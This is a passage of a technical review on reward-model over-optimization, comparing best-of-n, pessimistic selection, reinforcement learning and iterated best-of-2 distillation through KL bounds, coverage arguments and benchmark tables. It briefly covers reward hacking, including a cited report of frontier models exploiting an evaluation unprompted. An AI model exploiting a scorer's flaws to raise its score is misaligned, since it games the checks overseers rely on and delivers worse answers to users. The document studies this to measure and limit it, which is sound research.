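# Adaptive querying of a fixed reward model and the limits of reusing one scorer

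## Reward models, search methods and reused test sets

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much a person would like the answer. Companies that build language models rely on reward models because training requires judgments of hundreds of thousands of answers, and human judgment is slow and expensive. The number is called the proxy score because it stands in for the true reward, the quality that people actually want. A good reward model tracks the true reward fairly well on answers like those in its training data, but it can be badly wrong on unfamiliar ones. A procedure that searches for high scores will eventually find answers that the model scores too highly. If the search continues, the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward lags behind or falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

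Some search procedures draw many answers and keep the best one. Others use the scores they have already received to decide what to try next, and these seem likely to run into the scorer's errors sooner. Statisticians have proved a good deal about a similar problem, in which researchers use the same test set repeatedly. It is less clear how much of that work applies to reward models, because a reward model can be wrong in ways that a test set cannot.

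### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained mostly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with an annotator picking the better answer in each pair. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering, the other makes a vague remark about light and the atmosphere, and the annotator prefers the first. Annotators compare answers instead of scoring them because people calibrate numerical ratings poorly and use the scale differently from one another, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons are noisy too, and the same survey collects agreement rates of 63% to 77%, both among annotators and between annotators and researchers.

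Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 4.2 means little without another score to compare it with.

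Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. A reward model that scores the preferred answer three points higher than the other has a loss of about 0.05, and one that scores it three points lower has a loss of about 3.05, so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections. The network is normally a pretrained language model with its next-word output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Lambert notes that developers typically go through the comparisons only once, since repeated passes make the model overfit.

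The amount of data used to train reward models varies widely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs to train the helpfulness scorer behind its R1 model (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Another language model, rather than human labelers, judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear margin.

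### Why the scorer stays frozen

Casper and colleagues write that developers mostly collect preferences, fit the reward model and improve the language model one after another, so the reward model no longer changes by the time the language model trains against it. Developers could in principle run these steps together, but one reason they mostly don't is that updating the reward model takes more resources. Guo and colleagues avoided learned scorers for reasoning tasks partly because retraining them takes substantial computing power and complicates training. Developers would also have to pay annotators for new labels.

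A frozen scorer then answers a large number of queries. In the DeepSeek training, each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers. Preference scores were used only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, but that still allows up to about 205,000 scored answers, roughly three for every comparison used to train the helpfulness scorer. The team held back the preference scores until then because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, the exploitation of a scorer's flaws. The usual remedy is to collect fresh preference labels at intervals, but the right interval is hard to choose. Relabeling too often wastes information in the existing labels, while waiting too long lets the language model drift toward answers that the scorer judges unreliably.

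### Ways of searching for a high score

The simplest search is best-of-n. A language model writes n independent answers to a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user receives the top one. This search is not adaptive, because the scores only select among the answers and don't affect what the model writes. A convenient test is that a search is not adaptive if all the candidates could be written before the first score comes back.

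Rejection sampling is closely related to best-of-n, but it uses the winning answers as training data. Lambert describes generating ten to thirty or more answers per prompt, scoring each one, and then doing ordinary fine-tuning on the best. Within one round, the draws are as independent as in best-of-n. But if the developer repeats the procedure with the fine-tuned model, the scores from the first round influence the candidates in the next, which makes the search as a whole adaptive.

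Reinforcement learning repeats that loop at every training step. In the variant that DeepSeek used, the language model (the "policy") writes a group of answers to one question, and the scorer rates each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score (the baseline) from each rating and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more probable and the rest less probable. The updated model writes new answers, and the process continues for hundreds or thousands of steps. All the answers in a batch come from one version of the policy, but that version depends on the scores from every earlier batch. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard algorithm, computes the baseline differently but is adaptive in the same sense.

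Tree search uses scores to decide which partial answers to extend. It scores several possible opening steps, extends the promising ones, scores the extensions, and abandons branches that score poorly. This requires a scorer that can rate unfinished answers, such as a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of an argument.

In iterative revision, a program gives a language model its previous attempts and their results and asks for a better one. The method can also revise things other than answers to a prompt. *VERSE* (2026) applies it to agent harnesses, the instructions and code that surround a language model when it carries out tasks. Its optimizer never runs the validation tasks, but after each round it receives their losses and summaries of the outcomes, which influence the next harness. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies a similar loop in which a language model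 writes programs, and reports that frontier models exploit the evaluation even when they aren't prompted to attack it.

### KL divergence

Comparing such different methods requires a measure of how far each has moved the language model's behavior. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before optimization. The divergence is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio of each possible answer's new probability to its old one, then averaging these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

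Suppose that a model can give only two answers, a short one and a long one, and that the reference policy gives each half of the time. After optimization the long answer appears 90% of the time. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the reference policy gives the long answer half the time, a model that always gives it has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. If the reference policy gives the long answer only once in a hundred times, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, because KL divergence grows large when a model makes rare behavior common. Unlike an ordinary distance, it also depends on direction. Moving from a 50–50 split to 90–10 gives 0.37 nats, while moving back gives 0.51.

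Training also uses KL divergence to restrain the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the standard objective, in which the policy maximizes its average proxy score minus a constant times its divergence from the reference policy. The constant is the gain in score needed to offset each additional nat of divergence. In an earlier stage of the DeepSeek training, however, the team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not measure how far the policy had moved in total.

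### Sampling error and systematic error

A reward model's error on an answer is the proxy score minus the true reward. Part of this error is sampling error, which comes from the particular comparisons the annotators happened to make. For example, 40 out of 300 comparisons might set an answer with bullet points against one without, and the annotators might not care about bullet points. The bulleted answer would still win at least 26 of the 40 about 4% of the time by chance. If it won 26, a Bradley-Terry fit to those 40 choices would give bullet points a bonus of ln(26/14), or about 0.6 points. Such an accident is unlikely for any one feature, but a network can pick up hundreds of features, and some of them will look like preferences. Another 300 comparisons of the same kind would probably not show the same pattern, and with many thousands the bonus would shrink toward zero.

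Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove systematic error. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a reward model may learn that longer answers tend to win, after which the policy writes needlessly long answers that score well but help the user less. If annotators favor length beyond its usefulness, more of their comparisons will only estimate that bias more precisely. Developers can counter a bias they know about, as the DeepSeek team did by choosing pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths, but they can correct too little or too much. In experiments in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), policies trained against a frozen, continuous score improved and then declined, and their answers grew longer or shorter depending on how strongly the researchers had corrected the score for length. The paper's main method also froze its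 reward and did about as well as training with a verifier, so freezing the reward does not by itself make training fail.

A reward model can be wrong even when its annotators are unbiased. Casper and colleagues stress that many different reward functions can fit the same correctly labeled comparisons, even with infinite data, and that these functions may disagree on kinds of answers that the comparisons never covered. Optimization tends to produce such answers. A reward model can therefore predict held-out human choices well and still fail as an optimization target, because the relevant quantity, according to Liu and colleagues, is its error on the answers that the search selects rather than its average error on the answers that annotators saw.

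### Why a reused test set stops being a test

Machine-learning researchers encountered a version of this problem long before reward models. A developer measures a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions kept out of training. If its true accuracy is 70%, the measured figure will typically fall within 1.5 points of that, and the estimate is unbiased. The developer then tries a change, sees the score rise by a point, and keeps it. Some of that point may reflect a real improvement, and some may be luck with these particular questions. The next change builds on the first and is tested on the same questions. Because the developer keeps changes that happen to do well on these questions and discards those that happen to do badly, the lucky gains accumulate and the score increasingly overstates the model's true accuracy.

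Standard statistical guarantees, such as p-values and confidence intervals, hold only if the analyst chose the procedure without looking at the data, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues emphasize in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. A developer who uses each test result to choose the next model loses this independence, and correcting for the number of models tested is not enough to restore the guarantees. After ten rounds of feedback that reveals only "better" or "worse", the developer could have arrived at any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different models, and the test set would have to be accurate for all of them, not just the ten the developer built. The paper illustrates the danger with Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst fits an equation to variables that have no relationship to the outcome, drops those that look insignificant, and refits the equation with the rest. The remaining variables can then pass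 the usual significance tests even though they are unrelated to the outcome.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, note that the problem arises even when developers never see any test items, because the scores carry the information. The field that studies this problem is called adaptive data analysis. In the standard formulation, restated by Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, a mechanism holds n random samples from an unknown distribution. An analyst asks it for a series of averages, choosing each question based on the earlier answers, and every answer must be close to the average over the whole distribution. The theorems establish how many questions the mechanism can answer before an adversarial analyst forces it to give an inaccurate answer.

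Ordinary developers are not adversaries, and the damage from reusing a test set has often been mild in practice. Allouah and Duchi cite replications of image-recognition benchmarks with fresh data, in which absolute accuracy shifted but relative progress largely held up. They also cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on agents that repeatedly modify themselves and check the result on one benchmark, also observes that reuse often does less harm than worst-case theory predicts.

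A frozen reward model resembles the hidden test set in that it is based on a finite sample and people can keep querying it and adapting to its scores. Liu and colleagues make the same comparison. But adaptive data analysis deals with sampling error, the gap between a sample and the population behind it. It doesn't address bias in the population itself, such as annotators liking long answers too much.

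### Three meanings of "faster"

Whether adaptive search overfits faster depends on how overfitting is measured. One measure is how much of the scorer's error a search has exploited after a given number of queries, such as 1,000. The theory of reused test sets also counts queries, and this measure matters to anyone who limits access to a scorer. Another is how much true reward a policy has lost by the time it is a given number of nats from the reference policy. A third compares the true reward of two methods that reach the same proxy score, such as 2.0. A developer who sees only the proxy score needs this third comparison.

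These measures can differ widely. Raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 in best-of-n multiplies the queries by sixty but raises the divergence only from about 6 nats to about 10. A search that reached the same answers with a tenth of the queries would exploit the scorer ten times faster per query, but its answers would be no worse at the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues point out that divergence is also an imperfect measure, because a policy can drift in ways that add divergence without affecting the proxy score or the true reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior greatly while adding little divergence.

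Their experiments show the disagreement in real data. A large reward model stood in for the human judges, and the team optimized against smaller proxy reward models trained to imitate it. Reinforcement learning improved and over-optimized more slowly per nat than best-of-n did. The two methods looked much more alike when the results were plotted against the proxy score.

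## Choosing the best of many independent samples

Best-of-n is the natural baseline for judging adaptive search and is simple enough to analyze exactly. If a scorer's errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of a million answers has only about 50% more error than the highest-scoring of a thousand. Best-of-n does much worse when errors are rare and very large, or when they fall mainly on mediocre answers.

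### How the selected error grows with n

If every answer to a prompt has the same true reward, the scores differ only in their errors, and best-of-n picks the answer with the largest error. No other case is worse, because the selected answer's error can never exceed the largest in the batch.

Let the errors be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and write E for an average. For any positive number t, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all n answers, and each term in that sum averages exp(t²σ²/2). Hence

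exp(t × E[largest error]) ≤ E[exp(t × largest error)] ≤ n × exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[largest error] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n)/σ, which leaves

E[largest error] ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

For n = 1,024 the bound is 3.7σ, and the actual average is about 3.25σ. For a million draws the average is about 4.9σ.

### From draws to nats

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given one. Best-of-n makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u], and under best-of-n the average of ln u is −1/n. So

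KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 1,024 this comes to 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats.

Many papers have used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that when a model has a finite number of possible answers, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In their example, a model gives two answers equally often, and one scores higher. After ten draws the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true divergence is about 0.69. The true divergence can never exceed ln 2 in this example, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

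The formula fails here because the same answer turns up repeatedly. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is small. For n = 1,024, the overstatement is below 0.1 nats if every answer has a probability below about one in 21 million. Answers of a few paragraphs usually meet that condition, but multiple-choice letters and one-word replies don't. For short answers, a plot based on the formula makes best-of-n look less efficient per nat than it is.

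### A limit for every search method

The divergence also limits how much error any policy can collect, however it was found. The starting point is a standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for every policy and every positive t:

t × (average error under the policy) ≤ KL + ln E[exp(t × error)],

where the last average is over the reference policy's answers. Assume that the errors average zero under the reference policy and are sub-Gaussian, which means that the final term is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Roughly, extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve of width σ. Dividing by t and choosing the best t, as before, gives

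average error gained ≤ σ√(2 × KL).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives this bound for the gain in reward, and the same argument applies to the gain in error. Mroueh points out that the bound depends only on the tails of the distribution under the reference policy, so a better optimization algorithm can't exceed it.

At 5.93 nats, the bound is 3.44σ. Best-of-1,024 sampling already reaches 3.25σ, or 94% of it. If the errors are Gaussian, an adaptive search at the same divergence could therefore produce at most about 6% more error than independent sampling, though it might need far fewer queries.

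### When the true reward keeps rising

So far the true reward has been the same for every answer. Now let it vary, and let the proxy score be the true reward (the signal) plus an independent error (the noise), both Gaussian. A high score is then partly quality and partly luck, in proportion to the two variances:

true gain = proxy gain × Var(signal) / [Var(signal) + Var(noise)].

If signal and noise each have a variance of 1, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. The best of 1,024 answers gains about 4.6 points of proxy score and 2.3 points of true reward, and the best of a million gains about 6.9 and 3.4. The proxy score overstates the improvement by a growing amount, but true reward keeps rising, so a developer who has the compute for more draws would always benefit from them.

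Real scorers don't always behave this way. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward eventually fell, so at least one of the assumptions must have been false.

### Errors that depend on quality, and errors with heavy tails

The most doubtful assumption is that the scorer's errors are independent of the true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the true reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exactly right about answers whose true reward lies outside the range from −1 to 1, but inside that range it makes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, and none of the distributions has heavy tails. Yet raising the cutoff score from 1 to 3 lowers the average true reward of the selected answers from about 0.74 to about 0.34, because most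 answers that score above 3 are ordinary ones with a lucky error. The paper says this average approaches 0 as the cutoff keeps rising. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, the top of the noisy range, but in either case the true reward stops growing with the score.

Heavy-tailed errors are a problem even when they are independent of quality. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If this chance is 1/t³, the largest of n errors grows with the cube root of n, so a thousand times as many draws make it ten times as large.

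The bound based on KL divergence also no longer applies, because no finite σ satisfies its assumption. The reference policy gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion tries. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average error by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 tries raises it by a similar amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that such large increases at small divergences are possible for any heavy-tailed error distribution, so a KL penalty cannot rule them out. They also prove that if the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail and is independent of the error, the average true reward of answers scoring above a cutoff approaches the reference policy's average as the cutoff rises. An enormous score is then almost certainly due to one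 enormous error and is not evidence of quality.

Measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that actual reward models do not have heavy-tailed error. The scores that the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 outputs of a Llama 7B chat model looked roughly Gaussian. Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points and move more than 13 nats from the reference policy. Ordinary selection would gain far more over the same distance. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score does not prove a light-tailed error. Still, the declines that Gao and colleagues saw more likely occurred because error and quality are related, which is the explanation Kwa and colleagues favor.

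### One rare, overrated answer

A developer seldom knows the shape of a scorer's error distribution, but is more likely to know the scorer's mean squared error, ε², on ordinary answers from the reference policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that, with only this information, best-of-n can guarantee much less than the Gaussian case would suggest.

One of their constructions has only three possible answers. With n = 1,024 and ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, it looks like this:

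| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.955 |
| Overrated | 1 in 2,048 | 0.36 | 1 |

The scorer is off by 0.64 on the overrated answer, but that answer is so rare that it adds only 0.0002 to the mean squared error. Best-of-10 misses the good answer about a third of the time and falls short of the ideal by 0.35 on average. Best-of-50 nearly always finds the good answer and falls short by only about 0.02. Best-of-1,024 draws the overrated answer 39% of the time and chooses it whenever it appears, so its average shortfall is 0.25. With more draws, the shortfall approaches 0.64.

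In general the loss in such cases is on the order of √n × ε, and the average error under best-of-n can't be larger than that. This limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was. At n = 1,024 the limit is 32 times ε, compared with 3.4 times σ in the Gaussian bound. The two results are consistent because σ can be much larger than the typical size of an error. For example, an error of 0.64 that occurs once in 2,048 answers has a root-mean-square size of 0.014, but it satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition only if σ is at least about 0.16.

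The construction is tailored to n, since the overrated answer has to be just common enough to turn up among n samples. It shows that a low average error can't rule out such an answer, though not that any particular reward model has one. It also shows that a value of n that is safe for one prompt may be far too large for another.

### Coverage and the best achievable result

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the reference policy almost never gives good answers, a scorer can be badly wrong about them without its mean squared error showing it. Huang and colleagues measure this exposure with a coverage coefficient. Take a target policy that one would like to match, divide its probability for each answer by the reference policy's probability, and average the ratio over the target policy's answers:

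C = E[target probability / reference probability].

A low coefficient C means that the reference policy covers the target well. C is 1 if the target is the reference policy itself, and 100 if the target always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time.

They prove that for any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the reference policy allows, there is a combination of true reward and scorer for which the method falls short of the target by at least

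¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.02, the shortfall is at least 0.05. An error of 0.2 on answers that make up 1% of the reference policy's output is enough to reach the maximum allowed mean squared error, ε² = 0.0004. Two different true rewards can then fit the same scores, and more computation cannot determine which is right. The limit also applies to adaptive methods that have no access to the true reward.

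Best-of-n does not generally reach this limit. Apart from constants and logarithms, its guaranteed shortfall is

C/n + √(n × ε²).

Increasing n lowers the risk of not drawing a good enough answer (the C/n term) but raises the risk of choosing an overrated one (the other term). With C = 10 and ε = 0.02, the two terms balance at about n = 63, where each is 0.16, while √(C × ε²) is only 0.06. Huang and colleagues prove that a tighter analysis would not remove this weakness, because in some cases no choice of n does better than ε^(2/3), up to logarithms, even with good coverage.

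The exception is a target policy that never raises any answer's probability by a large factor. The relevant number is then the maximum of the ratio instead of its average, and a well-chosen n brings the shortfall close to the unavoidable one. This is why best-of-50 did so well in the three-answer example. The exception also covers tasks where answers are either right or wrong and the target policy spreads its probability over the right ones in the same proportions as the reference policy.

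### Pessimistic selection

Best-of-n has a single setting that controls both how many answers it examines and how strongly it favors the top score. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method that they call inference-time pessimism:

1. Draw n answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ. Choose the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
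3. Go through a batch of answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

The parameter β controls how cautious the method is. An answer's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, but for scores between 0 and 1 it never exceeds about 1/β times its original value, however large n is. In the three-answer example, the theoretically recommended value is β = ε/√C, or about 0.006. The overrated answer then makes up at most about 8% of the output, compared with 39% under best-of-1,024.

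With that β and enough draws, roughly √C/ε, the method's shortfall is on the order of √(C × ε²), which matches the limit for any method up to a constant. More draws do not weaken this guarantee. The ordinary KL penalty lacks such a guarantee because it weights answers by exp(score/β), which can multiply the probability of a rare answer enormously. Huang and colleagues note that in some cases no value of β makes it reach the limit.

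They tested both methods with up to 8,192 draws per question. The table lists the four scorers from smallest to largest. It shows the change in accuracy relative to the reference policy when Mistral-7B answered GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B parameters) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | +22.5% | +25.4% |
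| LLAMA-RM (3B) | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM (8B) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism improved the poor results from the weakest scorer but lost a sixth of the gain from the strongest. The comparison favors pessimism because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n fixed at 8,192 for best-of-n. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly. They had expected this because answers in these benchmarks are either right or wrong.

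A method that adjusts its caution to each prompt might avoid this drawback. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) looks at how many answers score near the maximum. If few do, the method selects almost as greedily as best-of-n, and if many do, it moves toward pessimistic selection. The paper calls the second case a "heavy tail", which is unrelated to heavy-tailed errors. It reports better results than fixed strategies on math, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks. However, the scores alone don't show whether the top-scoring answers are good.

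Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to identify individual answers whose scores are likely to be wrong. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use its prediction error to measure unfamiliarity. They subtract a multiple of that error from each answer's score before choosing the best answer. The training needs prompts but no human labels.

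They tested this "caution" penalty with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST scorer, for n from 1 to 512. The figures are percentages of correct answers, first at the best n and then at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Score only | Score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

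On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points, which pessimistic selection had rarely done. In one case the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favoring the expected format rather than better reasoning.

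Yu and colleagues trained the penalty network only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar problems. On both, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best. By n = 512 on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, selecting by reward led to wrong answers so often that the penalty could only partly offset the effect.

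## Why search that uses the scores needs fewer queries

Best-of-1,024 uses 1,024 scores to pick one answer, then starts again from the same reference policy for the next request. A search that builds on earlier scores can reach equally high-scoring answers with a small fraction of the queries. In two cases that are simple enough to calculate, such a search exploits the scorer's errors more with each query, but does no more harm than independent sampling at the same proxy score. A search does more harm at that score when it gets there through answers that the reference policy would almost never write.

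### Repeating best-of-2

Let F(s) be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores s or less. The best of m independent answers scores s or less only if all m of them do, which has probability F(s)ᵐ. Now suppose that a new model has learned to write answers with exactly this distribution, one at a time. The best of n answers from the new model scores s or less with probability

[F(s)ᵐ]ⁿ = F(s)ᵐⁿ.

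Best-of-n applied to a best-of-m policy is therefore exactly best-of-nm. If no two answers have the same score, this holds for the answers as well as their scores. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) used this fact to build a training method, *BOND* (best-of-N distillation). The model learns to imitate its own best-of-n answers, then the improved model does the same, and so on.

Ten rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-1,024, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each round scores two answers per prompt, so the whole process takes 20 scores per prompt instead of 1,024. It needs fewer scores because the model learns from each round. Once it has learned five rounds, every answer it writes is as good as the best of 32 answers from the original model, so later rounds don't have to score 32 answers to get one that good.

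If all answers are equally good and the scorer's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the highest-scoring of 20 independent draws has an average error of 1.87σ. Using the same 20 scores for ten rounds of best-of-2 raises that to 3.25σ. With q scores per prompt, the average error is at most σ√(2 ln q) for independent draws and σ√(q × ln 2) for repeated best-of-2. The limit for independent draws barely grows after the first few dozen queries, while the limit for repeated best-of-2 doubles whenever q quadruples.

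The final policy is the same as that of ordinary best-of-1,024, so it has the same true reward, the same proxy score and the same divergence from the reference policy. Any damage is also the same, but it arrives sooner. An exact example from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows how much sooner. A model has five possible answers. The best one has a true reward of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.8, and the model gives it 16% of the time. Two rarer answers, with probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%, have true rewards of only 0.4 and 0.1 but the highest proxy scores, 0.92 and 1. With these numbers, repeated best-of-2 gives the following results:

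| Rounds of best-of-2 | Scores per prompt | Equivalent n | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 12 | 64 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 0.10 |

True reward peaks after three rounds of repeated best-of-2, and after ten rounds the model is much worse than it was at the start. Ten rounds use 20 scores per prompt, and independent sampling with the same number of scores would still have an average true reward of 0.59. A developer who assumed that 20 scores per prompt were safe because best-of-20 had worked well would be badly wrong about repeated best-of-2.

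The KL divergence within each round is just as misleading. One round of best-of-2 moves the policy at most ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, from the previous round's policy. Over ten rounds these divergences sum to at most 1.9 nats, yet the final policy can be 5.9 nats from the reference policy, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that imitating best-of-n might resist reward hacking better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it uses only the ranking of the answers. An answer that the scorer overrates by a thousand points gains no more than one that narrowly comes first. This protection weakens quickly with repetition, since one round of best-of-2 can at most double an answer's probability, but ten rounds can multiply it by 1,024. With no limit on the number of rounds, the model eventually always gives the top-scoring answer, however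 bad it is. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) analyze this limit in *Faster WIND*, and also a version that mixes some of the reference policy back in after each round. With suitable proportions, the mixed version settles at a compromise between winning comparisons and staying close to the reference policy.

### What it costs to learn each round

The figure of 20 scores assumes that the model learns perfectly from each round, which is impossible with only two answers to one prompt. Suppose the scorer overrates an answer that the reference policy gives once in 2,048 tries. The chance that it appears among the two answers in the first round is about one in a thousand, so with a single prompt the model would almost certainly see no evidence that this answer wins.

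Training can find rare overrated answers because the model samples answers to many prompts. Among 100,000 prompts with a similar overrated answer, the model would draw that answer for about 98 in the first round. If those answers share a feature, such as a confident tone or a particular layout, the model can learn to use it on all prompts, including those where it never appeared, so the next round starts with more examples. If the scorer's errors have nothing in common across prompts, the model can't transfer what it learns and would need many more draws for each prompt. Adaptive training therefore has its largest advantage in exploiting errors that recur across prompts. These include biases such as a preference for length, and accidental patterns in the training comparisons if the scorer applies them widely.

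Sessa and colleagues tested repeated distillation on a summarization task. In one set of runs, the model imitated best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 answers from a fixed starting model. In the other, it imitated best-of-2 or best-of-4 answers from a starting model that they updated every 1,000 training steps. With a fixed starting model, the proxy score leveled off, and it did so earlier for smaller n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one round can make the model only as good as best-of-n of the model it imitates. With updates, the score kept rising. Plots of answer ranking against divergence from the original model showed essentially the same curve for both kinds of run, as the exact calculation predicts. These plots used only the proxy scorer, so they confirm that the two routes are equivalent in score and divergence but don't measure true reward.

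These runs used far more than two scores per prompt and round, since each step drew 16 answers per prompt just to estimate how an answer ranked. A cheaper version, which Google used to train its Gemma 1.1 models, draws three answers per prompt at each step. With 128 prompts per step and a refresh of the starting model about every 50 steps, one refresh takes

3 × 128 × 50 = 19,200 scores.

Ten refreshes take 192,000 scores. If each refresh amounted to a perfectly learned round of best-of-2, which is optimistic, the resulting model could write best-of-1,024 answers to any number of similar prompts without further scoring. Ordinary best-of-1,024 would use that many scores on about 188 prompts. Refreshing therefore saves the most scores for a developer who expects many requests, but for a handful of prompts independent sampling could easily need fewer. Yang and colleagues call iterated distillation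 "prohibitively expensive in practice" because of the samples and computation it takes, and propose a faster approximation.

An algorithm that uses few scores may also still need a lot of computation. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies algorithms that explore by drawing answers from a pretrained model. An algorithm can learn from little data even if the model rarely gives near-optimal answers, but the paper proves that poor coverage of those answers sets a minimum running time for every algorithm in its framework. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own confidence in an answer as the score. It finds that fine-tuning on best-of-n answers is as good as any method in the worst case if the starting model covers the high-scoring answers well, while reinforcement learning that deliberately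 explores can do without that coverage. Such exploration can therefore find good answers that sampling would miss, but this also helps it find a scorer's mistakes.

### Combining many small advantages

Repeated best-of-2 saves queries by never redoing work. A search can save more if it can learn about different features of an answer separately and then combine them.

Suppose that 10,000 numbers describe an answer, each measuring how much of a feature, such as formality, bullet points or hedging, the answer has compared with the average. Each feature has a weight in the true reward, and the scorer's weight is that true weight plus an error. All the true weights and errors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If people value a feature at 0.8 and the scorer's error is −0.3, the scorer's weight is 0.5. An answer's proxy score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the scorer's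 weight for it. To keep the comparison fair, every candidate's feature vector has length 1, meaning that the squares of its features add up to 1.

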